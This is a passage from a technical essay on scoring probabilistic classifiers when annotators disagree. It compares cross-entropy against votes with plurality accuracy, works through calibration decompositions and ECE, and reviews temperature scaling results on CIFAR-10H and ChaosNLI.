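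Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the label distribution is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. They consider a classifier that is 60% confident on an ambiguous item more valuable than one that is certain without justification. Their argument depends heavily on which disagreements count as legitimate.

### Mistakes in the votes

Some votes are errors that the voters themselves would take back. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, giving each pair one or more labels and writing a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators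 who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

When the annotators checked their own explanations, they still accepted 1,712 of the 1,933. Counting each label once per sentence pair, the check reduced the labels from 878 to 749, so about 15% were errors. In one pair, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators had used all three labels, but only neutral remained after the check. Even in this pair, error is hard to separate from opinion, because two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction that its author had rejected.

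Voters' mistakes matter because a classifier has to predict them to get the best score. Suppose every attentive voter would choose the same one of ten classes, but 5% of votes are random clicks. The best possible prediction gives the correct class 0.955 and every other class 0.005, and its cross-entropy is 0.28. A classifier that gives the correct class 0.9999 and spreads the rest evenly gets a worse score, 0.51, even though near-certainty about the item is justified.

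This is a better reason to clean the votes than to replace them with the plurality label. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the errors, the pairs still had 1.5 labels each on average. These pairs came from a dataset selected for disagreement, so neither the error rate nor the remaining variation is typical of ordinary data. But the two targets differ most on items like these, and most of their variation was not error by the annotators' own standards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as measurements with error, and uses the repeated judgments in VariErr NLI to separate the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators.

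### The wrong crowd

Even careful votes can come from the wrong population of annotators. Inoshita defines the label distribution p relative to a population of annotators, their instructions, the context they see and the labels they can choose from, so changing any of these can change p. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that annotators' demographics affect their judgments of politeness, and take it as a sign that the disagreement is real. This evidence also means that a classifier can match one crowd's votes very well and be wrong about another's.

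Scoring against the plurality label has the same problem and can make it worse. Suppose the crowd splits 60–40 on an item, while the classifier's users would split 40–60. A classifier that predicts the users' split exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.754 against the crowd's votes, only 0.081 above the minimum possible, but its plurality accuracy on the item is 0. With either score, the remedy is to recruit annotators who resemble the users.

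A more basic objection is that a distribution over a mixed crowd may describe nobody in it. If two equally large groups always give opposite answers, a 50–50 prediction has the best possible cross-entropy but is useless for predicting any one person's answer. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore included a second task in their competition, in which systems had to predict the labels of particular annotators. But 50–50 is still the best prediction for a system that doesn't know which annotator gave the label.

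### When the crowd misses a fact

A vote share can differ from the probability that a label is correct. If 66% of people say that a picture shows a dog, the share of such pictures that show dogs may not be 66%, because the same feature may mislead everyone. Suppose that a classifier uses a feature of the deer photograph that most people miss, and gives deer 0.90, dog 0.08 and horse 0.02. Its cross-entropy against the votes is 2.01, not much better than the 2.30 for equal probabilities on all ten classes, but its log loss against the official label is only 0.105.

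Ishida and colleagues' results for the Vision Transformer showed that such classifiers exist. They are strong evidence against using the votes to measure how well a classifier recognises photographed objects. If somebody has verified the correct label, hard-label cross-entropy against it is the better score, and it is strictly proper for the probability that each label is correct.

The objection is much weaker for judgments such as whether a remark is polite or whether a reader would infer one sentence from another. In these tasks the classifier should predict what people would say, rather than a separate fact such as whether a photo shows a deer, and the votes are direct evidence of what people would say.

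### Imperfect classifiers

Cross-entropy is provably best when a classifier predicts the true probabilities, but no real classifier does so perfectly. Other strictly proper scores, such as the Brier score, are also best at the true probabilities, yet they can rank two imperfect classifiers differently. Cross-entropy penalizes near-zero probabilities unusually heavily when those labels received votes, so very bad predictions on a few items can outweigh slightly better predictions on many others.

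There is still a good argument for ranking imperfect classifiers by cross-entropy. If annotators vote independently, the probability of the whole set of votes is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that product, divided by the number of votes. The classifier with the lower cross-entropy therefore gave the observed votes a higher probability. On the deer photograph, A gave the 50 votes about 31 billion times the probability that B gave them. That is a strong reason to prefer A for predicting votes, however far both are from the floor. It is no reason to prefer A if only the top-1 class will be used, because both classifiers rank dog first.

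## How the two rankings come apart

Suppose a dataset has 100 items and two classes. Annotators are unanimous on 80 items (the clear items) and split 60–40 on the other 20 (the disputed items). We compare two invented methods, A and B, which are unrelated to the classifiers A and B in the deer example. Method A gives the plurality class a probability of 0.99 on every item. Method B gives it 0.95 on the clear items, 0.55 on ten of the disputed items, and 0.45 on the other ten, so B's top-1 class is the less popular one on those last ten.

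| Score | Method A | Method B | Best possible | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality accuracy | 100% | 90% | 100% | A |
| Random-annotator accuracy | 92% | 90% | 92% | A |
| Cross-entropy against the votes | 0.378 | 0.181 | 0.135 | B |
| Hard-label cross-entropy (plurality label) | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0 | A |

On a clear item, A's cross-entropy is −ln 0.99, or 0.010, and B's is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. On a disputed item, A's is −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01, or 1.848. B's is 0.678 when it assigns the plurality class a probability of 0.55 and 0.718 when it assigns 0.45, for an average of 0.698. Weighting clear items at 80% and disputed items at 20% gives the totals in the table.

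A gets every plurality label right and B misses ten, yet B's cross-entropy against the votes is less than half of A's. The disputed items account for 0.370 of A's cross-entropy of 0.378, because 40% of their votes went to a class to which A assigned almost no probability.

### The reference label

A ranks first again when cross-entropy is computed against the plurality label instead of the votes. The reversal therefore depends on the reference as well as the score.

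Changing the reference changes only A's score. B gives each class a probability of 0.55 on half of the disputed items and 0.45 on the other half, so its average log loss on them is 0.698 whichever class the reference favours. A's score drops from 0.378 to 0.010 because the new reference leaves out the dissenting votes, which caused nearly all of A's loss.

Even a method that predicted the vote shares exactly would lose to A on hard-label cross-entropy, by 0.102 to 0.010.

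Official labels sometimes differ from the plurality label. Suppose they differ on a few of the disputed items, and B is still right on half of the 20. Each such item adds about 0.046 to A's hard-label cross-entropy and nothing to B's. With three such items, A's cross-entropy is still lower, at 0.148 against B's 0.181. With four, it rises to 0.194, which is worse than B's, even though A's accuracy is 96% and B's is 90%. The two rankings can therefore also differ with one label per item, if the confident method is wrong on a few items.

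### Three parts of A's cross-entropy

A's cross-entropy against the votes is 0.243 above the floor. Part of this excess comes from overconfidence, which is easy to correct. It also comes from treating clear and disputed items alike, which is harder to correct.

To separate the parts, group together all items that get the same prediction q, and write p̄ for the average label distribution in the group. Cross-entropy is linear in the votes, so the group's average cross-entropy is the cross-entropy between p̄ and q, which equals H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖q). The entropy of the average distribution, H(p̄), exceeds the average entropy of the items by exactly the average of KL(p‖p̄). Averaging over the whole dataset then gives

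cross-entropy = average H(p) + average KL(p‖p̄) + average KL(p̄‖q)

The first term is the entropy floor. The last is the calibration error, which is zero if each prediction equals the average of the votes on the items that receive it. The middle term is usually called the grouping loss, which *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes as the variation of the true probabilities around their average. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) credits this three-way split to Kull and Flach (2015), who showed that it holds for any proper score.

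Suppose that each class is the plurality class on half of the clear items and half of the disputed ones. A's top-1 class then gets 100% of the votes on 80 items and 60% on 20, an average of 92%. Putting 0.92 in p̄ gives the first row of the table, and the same calculation for B gives the second:

| | Entropy floor | Failure to tell disputed items from clear ones | Calibration error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
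| Method A | 0.135 | 0.144 | 0.099 | 0.378 |
| Method B | 0.135 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.181 |

A's calibration error is overconfidence, since it outputs 0.99 when the average is 0.92. B's is mostly underconfidence, since it outputs 0.95 on items where everyone agrees. But most of the difference between their scores arises because B's outputs separate the clear items from the disputed ones and A's don't.

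Temperature scaling removes only the last part of A's excess. A's logits are 4.60 apart on every item, so dividing them by a single temperature changes every 0.99 to the same new value. The best value is 0.92, which requires a temperature of about 1.88 and lowers A's cross-entropy from 0.378 to 0.279. A's accuracy stays at 100%, and its cross-entropy is still higher than B's, even if B is not rescaled. Rescaling B with its own best temperature, about 0.47, lowers its cross-entropy to 0.145.

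A more flexible correction wouldn't help A either, because any formula that takes only A's output must give the same result for items with the same output. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes this problem more generally as grouping loss, the information a classifier discards when it reduces an item to a prediction. Recalibration cannot fix this loss. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and a classifier can be perfectly calibrated yet fail to distinguish the two kinds of item.

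*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls the sum of the floor and the grouping loss the refinement error. This is the score a method would have after perfect recalibration, which here is 0.279 for A and 0.139 for B. It is useful for choosing between methods that will be recalibrated anyway. But it is hard to measure on a real network because hardly any two items get exactly the same prediction, so the researcher has to decide which predictions are close enough to group.

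A single method could beat B on both accuracy and cross-entropy. If it kept A's top-1 classes but lowered the confidence to 0.60 on the disputed items, its accuracy would be 100% and its cross-entropy 0.143. It would need to recognise which items people dispute, and A's output does not contain that information.

### Decisions at every threshold

For two classes, cross-entropy and accuracy both measure the cost of decisions. They differ in which decisions they count.

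Suppose posts are classified as harmful or harmless, and a moderator removes a post if its predicted probability q of being harmful is at least some threshold c. Removing a harmless post incurs a loss of c, and leaving up a harmful one incurs a loss of 1 − c. A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits a moderator who thinks that wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving one up. If a share p of annotators call the post harmful, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from removing it and p(1 − c) from leaving it up. Removal has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than c, but a moderator who doesn't know p has to compare q with c instead.

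Now add up the costs over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with weight 1/(c(1 − c)). If an annotator votes "harmful", the moderator makes a mistake at every threshold above q, and each one costs 1 − c. The weighted total is

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from q to 1 of dc/c = −ln q

If the vote is "harmless", the mistakes are at the thresholds up to q, and each costs c:

∫ from 0 to q of c/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from 0 to q of dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − q)

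These are the log losses of the two votes. Their average over votes and items is the cross-entropy against the votes, so this cross-entropy equals the expected loss from the moderator's decisions, summed over all thresholds with that weight.

Accuracy uses only the threshold c = 1/2, where both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1/2. Random-annotator accuracy is therefore 1 minus twice the expected penalty at that threshold.

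In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) trace this idea to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971), and credit its most general form to Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Schervish's method of comparing forecasters includes every proper score and every simple two-decision problem as special cases. In Buja and colleagues' version, each proper score for two classes has its own weight function over the thresholds, and accuracy puts all the weight on 1/2. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the result to argue that people who don't know their threshold in advance should stop choosing classifiers by accuracy.

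The table applies this to a disputed post that 60% of annotators call harmful. It gives the extra cost of acting on each method's prediction instead of the true vote share:

| Threshold | A (predicts 0.99) | B (predicts 0.55) | B (predicts 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| All thresholds, weighted | 1.175 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

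Each entry follows a rule that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) takes from Buja and colleagues. The extra loss at threshold c is the distance between p and c if c lies between p and q, and zero otherwise. The last row is the KL divergence of each prediction from the votes.

Accuracy depends only on the first row, where B sometimes makes a mistake and A never does. But a moderator who uses A's prediction makes the wrong decision at every threshold between 0.60 and 0.99. For example, a threshold of 0.90 is appropriate when wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it up. A's prediction is 0.99, so the moderator removes the post, even though 40% of annotators think it is harmless.

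Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, found the same limitation of accuracy when they compared formulas for combining two probabilities into one. Given 0.3 and 0.8, the simple average is 0.55, while a formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events occurs gives 0.86. Both results are above 1/2 and lead to the same decision, so we cannot tell from accuracy which formula suits the problem.

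### Which thresholds deserve weight

The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is smallest at c = 1/2 and grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. Flores and colleagues explain that it gives equal weight to equal ranges of the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). The thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore have the same total weight as those from 0.9 to about 0.988. Almost three quarters of A's 1.175 in the table comes from thresholds above 0.9.

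Whether B's win matters thus depends partly on whether anyone will use such thresholds. If the moderator's threshold is certain to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, both methods always lead to the right decision on the clear items. On the disputed items, the weighted extra cost within this range averages 0.023 for A and 0.025 for B, so A is slightly better. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, A's cost rises to 0.105 while B's stays at 0.025. B's advantage in this example comes entirely from thresholds outside roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

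This is a real objection to choosing a method by cross-entropy alone. Assel and colleagues raised an earlier version of it in 2017, complaining that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by computing log loss or the Brier score over only a plausible range of thresholds, which seems right when the range is known. This is less helpful for a public benchmark, whose users may weigh errors very differently.

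The same objection applies more strongly to accuracy, because it assumes a single threshold. Flores and colleagues note that in criminal sentencing, accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. The same researchers had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was still the most common metric at two of the conferences, while log loss and the Brier score were rare at all three.

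The representation also assumes that people set their thresholds according to how bad each kind of error is, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, and that they take the predictions at face value. A moderator who has learned to read A's 0.99 as 0.92 will do better than the table suggests. But this moderator still removes the disputed posts at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.92, where leaving them up would be better, and leaves up clearly harmful posts at thresholds above 0.92. Averaged over all 100 items, the weighted loss from those mistakes is 0.144, the same grouping loss that remained after temperature scaling.

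### Limits on reversals

Predicting p exactly gives the best possible result on both cross-entropy against the votes and random-annotator accuracy, so these scores can rank two methods in opposite orders only when neither predicts p exactly.

In practice, models are too limited to match the true label probabilities everywhere, and the best compromise for cross-entropy need not be the best for accuracy. Buja and colleagues show that fitting a separate model for each threshold gives a total loss at least as low as fitting one model for all of them. A simple model may be able to draw the boundary at 1/2 accurately or give good probabilities near 0.9, but not both. The version with the lowest cross-entropy may then be less accurate than another version.

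A low KL divergence limits how much accuracy a classifier can lose. The random-annotator accuracy it loses on an item is at most √(2 KL(p‖q)), for any number of classes.

To prove this, let m be the plurality class and ŷ the classifier's top-1 class. The lost accuracy is p(m) − p(ŷ). Since q(ŷ) is at least as large as q(m), adding q(ŷ) − q(m) cannot make the total smaller, and so

p(m) − p(ŷ) ≤ [p(m) − q(m)] + [q(ŷ) − p(ŷ)] ≤ Σ |p_k − q_k|

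The other ingredient is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

KL(p‖q) ≥ ½ (Σ |p_k − q_k|)²

Together, the two steps give the bound. Both appear in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026), which extends Pinsker's inequality to a family of proper scores.

For two classes, Pinsker's inequality follows from the threshold representation. If p and q are the probabilities of the first class, KL(p‖q) is the integral of |p − c|/(c(1 − c)) over the thresholds c between p and q. Because c(1 − c) is at most 1/4, this is at least four times the integral of |p − c|, which is 2(p − q)². This is Pinsker's lower bound, since the absolute differences for the two classes sum to 2|p − q|. With more classes, we can merge the classes where p_k is greater than q_k into one group and the rest into another.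 Merging leaves the sum of absolute differences unchanged. It cannot increase the KL divergence, because the full divergence is the divergence between the merged groups plus a non-negative average of the divergences within them.

The same bound applies to averages over a dataset, because the square root is concave. B's average KL divergence is 0.046, so it could have lost up to 30 points of random-annotator accuracy, but it lost 2.

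The bound is often this loose, but it can't be improved much in general. Suppose a classifier gives the more popular class of a 60–40 item a probability of 0.499. It then predicts the less popular class and loses 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in accuracy. The KL divergence is about 0.0205, so the bound is 0.203. The bound guarantees that a classifier is within one point of the highest possible random-annotator accuracy only if its KL divergence is at most 0.00005, which is far smaller than the gap between almost any two methods. The bound therefore rules out extreme reversals but not the modest ones people are likely to see.

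A classifier with a small KL divergence from the crowd's label distribution can still have low plurality accuracy when labels are nearly tied. If every item in a dataset has a 51–49 split and the classifier always gives the more popular class a probability of 0.499, its plurality accuracy is zero even though its KL divergence is about 0.0002.

The converse of the bound fails too, because a classifier with perfect accuracy can have an arbitrarily high cross-entropy. If A raised its confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999, it would still match every plurality label, but its cross-entropy against the votes would rise from 0.378 to 0.737 and keep rising without limit as its confidence approached 1.

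*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) shows that a small regret guarantees a prediction close to the true distribution if and only if the score is strictly proper. Cross-entropy is strictly proper and accuracy isn't, so good cross-entropy is some evidence of good accuracy, but the reverse inference is very weak.

Too little confidence raises cross-entropy less than too much. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image whose true probability of showing a cat is 0.9, for which a model predicts 0.55. The model's regret is 0.29 under log loss and zero under accuracy. With two classes, an underconfident method that picks the more popular class has a cross-entropy of at most ln 2 (0.693) on any item, while an overconfident method's cross-entropy on a disputed item has no upper limit.

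### When to expect a reversal

The first condition is a large enough share of disputed items. The table keeps A's and B's behaviour on each kind of item the same and changes only the mix:

| Share of disputed items | B's plurality accuracy (A's is 100%) | A's cross-entropy | B's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 2% | 99% | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| 5% | 97.5% | 0.102 | 0.084 |
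| 20% | 90% | 0.378 | 0.181 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.929 | 0.375 |

A gains 0.041 over B on each clear item and loses 1.150 on each disputed one, so B takes the lead when about 3.5% of the items are disputed. If A's confidence were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the two would tie on the clear items and a single disputed item would put B ahead. The break-even share therefore depends on how confident the methods are. The ranking can still reverse on a dataset where most items are easy, such as CIFAR-10H, if one method is very overconfident. It can reverse with much less overconfidence where most items are disputed, as in the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI.

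Reversals are also more likely when the two methods have similar accuracies. If they are equally accurate in the long run, which one scores higher on a given test set is random. The accuracy ranking then contradicts the cross-entropy ranking about half the time, however far apart the cross-entropies are.

When the gap in accuracy is larger, it matters which items the less accurate method gets wrong. A method that picks the wrong class on a unanimous two-class item gives the right class a probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy on that item is at least 0.693. On a 60–40 item, the same mistake can leave cross-entropy only 0.020 above the floor. B had the lower cross-entropy despite being 10 points behind in plurality accuracy because all ten of its mistakes were on disputed items. If B had instead given the plurality class 0.55 on every disputed item but given 0.95 to the wrong class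 on ten clear ones, its plurality accuracy would still be 90%, but its cross-entropy would be 0.471, and A would be better on both measures.

Finally, the methods have to differ in confidence. Suppose that two methods both give their top-1 class the same probability a on every item of a two-class dataset, with a above 0.5, and that r is a method's random-annotator accuracy. Its cross-entropy against the votes is

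−r ln a − (1 − r) ln(1 − a)

The cross-entropy always falls as r rises, so the method with the higher random-annotator accuracy also has the lower cross-entropy. These two scores therefore cannot rank the methods in opposite orders.

If each method uses a single confidence for all items, and that confidence can differ between methods, a reversal is possible but recalibration removes it. The best confidence for each method is its random-annotator accuracy r. Its cross-entropy is then the entropy of an r to 1 − r split, which falls as r rises above 0.5, so the method with the higher accuracy also has the lower cross-entropy. A reversal between these two scores can survive recalibration only if the less accurate method's confidence varies from item to item and tends to be lower where annotators disagree.

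## Calibration to one label and calibration to the votes

Researchers can recalibrate a trained classifier by adjusting its probabilities to fit the labels on held-out items. If annotators disagreed about those items, researchers can fit the probabilities to either the plurality labels or the votes. The choice changes the classifier's probabilities and its cross-entropy, and it can change which of two classifiers has the lower cross-entropy.

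### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence on an item is the probability it gives to its top-1 class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c, a share c of the predictions made with that confidence is correct. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

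A real network hardly ever gives exactly the same confidence twice, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that the classifier gets right, and conf(b) is its average confidence on them. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width.

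"Right" requires a reference label. Take the invented methods A and B from the 100-item example, in which annotators were unanimous on 80 items and split 60–40 on 20, and add a method that predicts the vote shares exactly:

| | ECE against the plurality label | ECE against a random annotator's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Method B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exact vote shares | 0.08 | 0 |

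A always has a confidence of 0.99. Its predictions match every plurality label but only 92% of votes. On the disputed items, which make up a fifth of the data, the exact method has a confidence of 0.60. Its predictions also match every plurality label there, so it looks 40 points underconfident when measured against those labels. Measuring calibration against the votes instead reverses the ranking.

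### Perfect predictions with a bad score

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, start from the requirement that a classifier which predicts the distribution of human judgments count as perfectly calibrated. ECE against the plurality label does not meet this requirement, because such a classifier is 100% accurate in every bin but its confidence is only the largest vote share. Its ECE is therefore one minus the average largest vote share, which would be about 0.05 on CIFAR-10H.

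On the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, Baan and colleagues calculated an ECE of 0.25 for the perfect predictor and 0.14 for a RoBERTa model. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. A variant of ECE that checks each class separately also ranked the perfect predictor last. To score well on such data, a classifier has to deviate from the vote shares.

They proposed comparing predictions with votes item by item instead. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted probabilities and vote shares. When temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, this measure fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The comparison is a little unfair to temperature scaling, because they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE against plurality labels and didn't try one fitted to the votes.

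They also found that rescaling made the network more uncertain than the crowd. Its entropy went from an average of 0.26 below the crowd's to 0.12 above it. Some excess uncertainty is appropriate, though, for a network that can't tell clear items from disputed ones, because its best prediction is the average of their label distributions.

A predicted probability of 0.6 can mean either the chance that the classifier's answer is right or the share of people who would give that answer. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that both matter and that one predicted distribution cannot express both. If a model gives all classes equal probability, a user can't tell whether every answer is reasonable or the model is uncertain. The paper proposes using the predicted distribution to represent human disagreement and estimating the model's own errors separately.

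### Drawing labels from the votes

Tao and colleagues accept much of this criticism but keep ECE because it describes the overconfidence a user would experience when seeing one annotator's label at a time. They draw one label per item at random from its votes, calculate ECE against the drawn labels, repeat this 100 times and average the results. Apart from sampling error, a bin's accuracy is then the random-annotator accuracy of its items, so a perfect predictor of the votes scores close to zero.

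This fixes the reference label, but ECE remains a weak test. If method A always had a confidence of 0.92, its ECE against drawn labels would be about zero, even though it still couldn't distinguish unanimous items from disputed ones. Tao and colleagues also report cross-entropy against the votes, which penalises this failure.

The random draws also add noise. With about 1,550 test items spread over ten bins, as in the ChaosNLI experiment, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of 2 to 3 percentage points, by a rough calculation. Averaging the ECE over 100 draws doesn't remove this noise, because each draw's ECE is a sum of absolute values, so chance errors can't cancel between draws. A simple remedy is to use the vote share of the top-1 class as the item's accuracy instead of drawing labels.

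### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling works as follows:

1. Train the network and leave its weights alone from then on.
2. Run it on a calibration set of labelled items that it wasn't trained on, and save the logits.
3. Divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, and apply the softmax.
4. Calculate the cross-entropy against the calibration labels, and find the T that makes it lowest.
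5. Divide the logits of every new item by the same T.

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. Classifier B from the opening example had logits of 6, 3 and 0 on the deer photograph. Dividing them by a temperature of 3 gives 2, 1 and 0, which are classifier A's logits, so B's cross-entropy on the photograph falls from 1.311 to 0.828. The top-1 class is still dog, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest.

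The choice of labels matters in step 4. For the deer photograph alone, the best temperature is about 2.97 when the loss is computed against the votes. When it is computed against the plurality label, there is no best temperature, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the probability of dog approaches 1.

Temperature scaling, which fits one number, works very well with ordinary single labels. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. The network's error rate stayed at 27.83%.

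### One accuracy, three cross-entropies

Tao and colleagues tested both kinds of label on CIFAR-10H. They used 5,000 images to fit the temperature and the other 5,000 to evaluate two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16). The table gives the cross-entropy against the votes:

| | ResNet-50 (97.3% accuracy) | ViT-B/16 (98.1% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.692 | 0.678 |
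| Temperature fitted to plurality labels | 0.363 (T = 2.03) | 0.346 (T = 2.04) |
| Temperature fitted to votes | 0.293 (T = 3.18) | 0.278 (T = 3.07) |

Each network has the same accuracy in all three rows, but its cross-entropy more than halves. Accuracy is blind to the entire improvement.

Most of the improvement in cross-entropy doesn't require votes. For the ResNet-50, fitting the temperature to plurality labels lowers cross-entropy by 0.329, and fitting it to votes instead lowers it by another 0.070. That second reduction is still large relative to the avoidable cross-entropy that remains. With an entropy floor of about 0.17, it lowers the avoidable part from about 0.19 to 0.12. Using votes makes a larger difference to ECE against drawn labels, which is 4.97% without temperature scaling, 4.29% with the plurality temperature and 1.51% with the vote temperature.

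The table also contains a rank reversal. The ResNet-50 with a temperature fitted to votes has a lower cross-entropy than the ViT with one fitted to plurality labels (0.293 against 0.346), although the ViT is more accurate. If both networks get the same treatment, the ViT does better on both scores. Someone who compared the networks using results from different rows could easily mistake an effect of the calibration labels for an effect of the architecture.

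### Why plurality labels make the temperature too low

Write β for 1/T. An item's cross-entropy is ln Σ exp(βz_k) − β Σ p_k z_k, and its derivative with respect to β is

Σ q_k z_k − Σ p_k z_k

where q is the rescaled prediction. At the best temperature, this difference averages to zero over the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, derive the equivalent condition for single labels and prove that the loss is convex in β. Both results extend to votes because cross-entropy is linear in p.

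Replacing the votes with the plurality label m changes only the last term, from the vote-weighted average logit to z_m. If m is also the classifier's top-1 class, z_m is the largest logit, so it is at least that average. The derivative is then lower, which moves the optimum to a larger β and a smaller T. If the top-1 class is not m, the item can have the opposite effect. Overall, plurality labels give a lower temperature whenever the mean of z_m over the calibration set is higher than the mean of the vote-weighted logit. An accurate classifier will almost always meet this condition.

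Tao and colleagues prove a narrower version. They assume a cluster of ambiguous items on which the plurality label is always the same class and the classifier gives that class more than its true share of the votes. Lowering T always reduces the plurality-label loss on such items. The loss against the votes is lowest when the predicted probability is about equal to the vote share, which requires a higher T. The temperature for the whole calibration set is a compromise between these items and the rest.

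The loss on clear items that the classifier gets right also falls as T falls, so the upward pressure on the temperature has to come from errors, not from unambiguous items in general, as they claim in their sketch. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a classifier matches every calibration label, the loss keeps falling until T = 0. Method A matches every plurality label, so fitting its temperature to those labels would drive its confidence towards 1, even though its best temperature for the votes is 1.88.

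Tao and colleagues also argue that the damage grows with disagreement, assuming the classifier is about equally confident on clear and ambiguous items. Their CIFAR-10H results fit this. With the plurality temperature, the gap between the top-1 class's confidence and its vote share averaged about 2 percentage points on nearly unanimous images and about 18 on the most contested ones.

Calibration can appear to improve when checked against plurality labels while getting worse against the votes, as a toy experiment with three clusters of points shows. Two clusters had certain labels. In the middle one, 70% of the labels were class 1 and 30% were class 2, so the plurality label was always class 1. A small network was trained on plurality labels, and a temperature was then fitted to the same kind of label. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. ECE against plurality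 labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against labels drawn from the clusters' label distributions rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections had the same effect, with ECEs of 9.70% and 9.65% against drawn labels.

On the real votes in CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, fitting to plurality labels lowered both networks' ECE against drawn labels, but not by enough. Fitting did harm in the toy experiment only because the network started out underconfident about the plurality labels, which is unusual for large networks.

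### Sentence pairs

For ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues combined the SNLI and MNLI pairs and again used half for fitting and half for testing. They took two language models already trained on MNLI:

| | RoBERTa-large: cross-entropy | ECE, drawn labels | DeBERTa-v3: cross-entropy | ECE, drawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.384 | 27.79% | 2.148 | 35.97% |
| Temperature fitted to plurality labels | 0.886 | 10.55% | 0.900 | 11.63% |
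| Temperature fitted to votes | 0.862 | 3.22% | 0.877 | 3.45% |

Without temperature scaling, the models predict the votes worse than equal probabilities for the three classes, which would give a cross-entropy of 1.10. Either temperature brings the cross-entropy below that. The remaining ECE of about 3% is close to what the random draws alone would produce.

Tao and colleagues conclude that ChaosNLI amplifies the problem, which is true of ECE but not of cross-entropy. Fitting the temperature to the votes instead of the plurality labels lowers cross-entropy by about 0.02 on ChaosNLI, compared with 0.07 on CIFAR-10H. One likely reason is that the models get many of the ChaosNLI plurality labels wrong, and these errors already raise the temperature fitted to those labels. On CIFAR-10H, the temperature fitted to plurality labels leaves tiny probabilities on classes that receive a few votes, and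 cross-entropy penalises those heavily.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested nine combinations of network and data on the same two datasets. In all nine, the temperature fitted to votes was higher than the one fitted to single labels, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentence pairs. Using single labels instead of votes raised the Brier score, which adds up squared differences between predicted probabilities and vote shares, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

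Dogah and Tao and colleagues found effects in the same direction, but Dogah's estimate for sentence pairs is probably inflated. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote temperature on half of the contested test items, so the gap reflects a change of data as well as a change of labels. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same items, and their Brier gap on ChaosNLI was only about 0.02.

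*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibration with retraining on three datasets. In one, five annotators rated the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments and agreed unanimously on just 4.1% of them. On all three datasets, recalibrating an existing model achieved most of the available improvement in matching the votes, and retraining on the label distributions added a little more.

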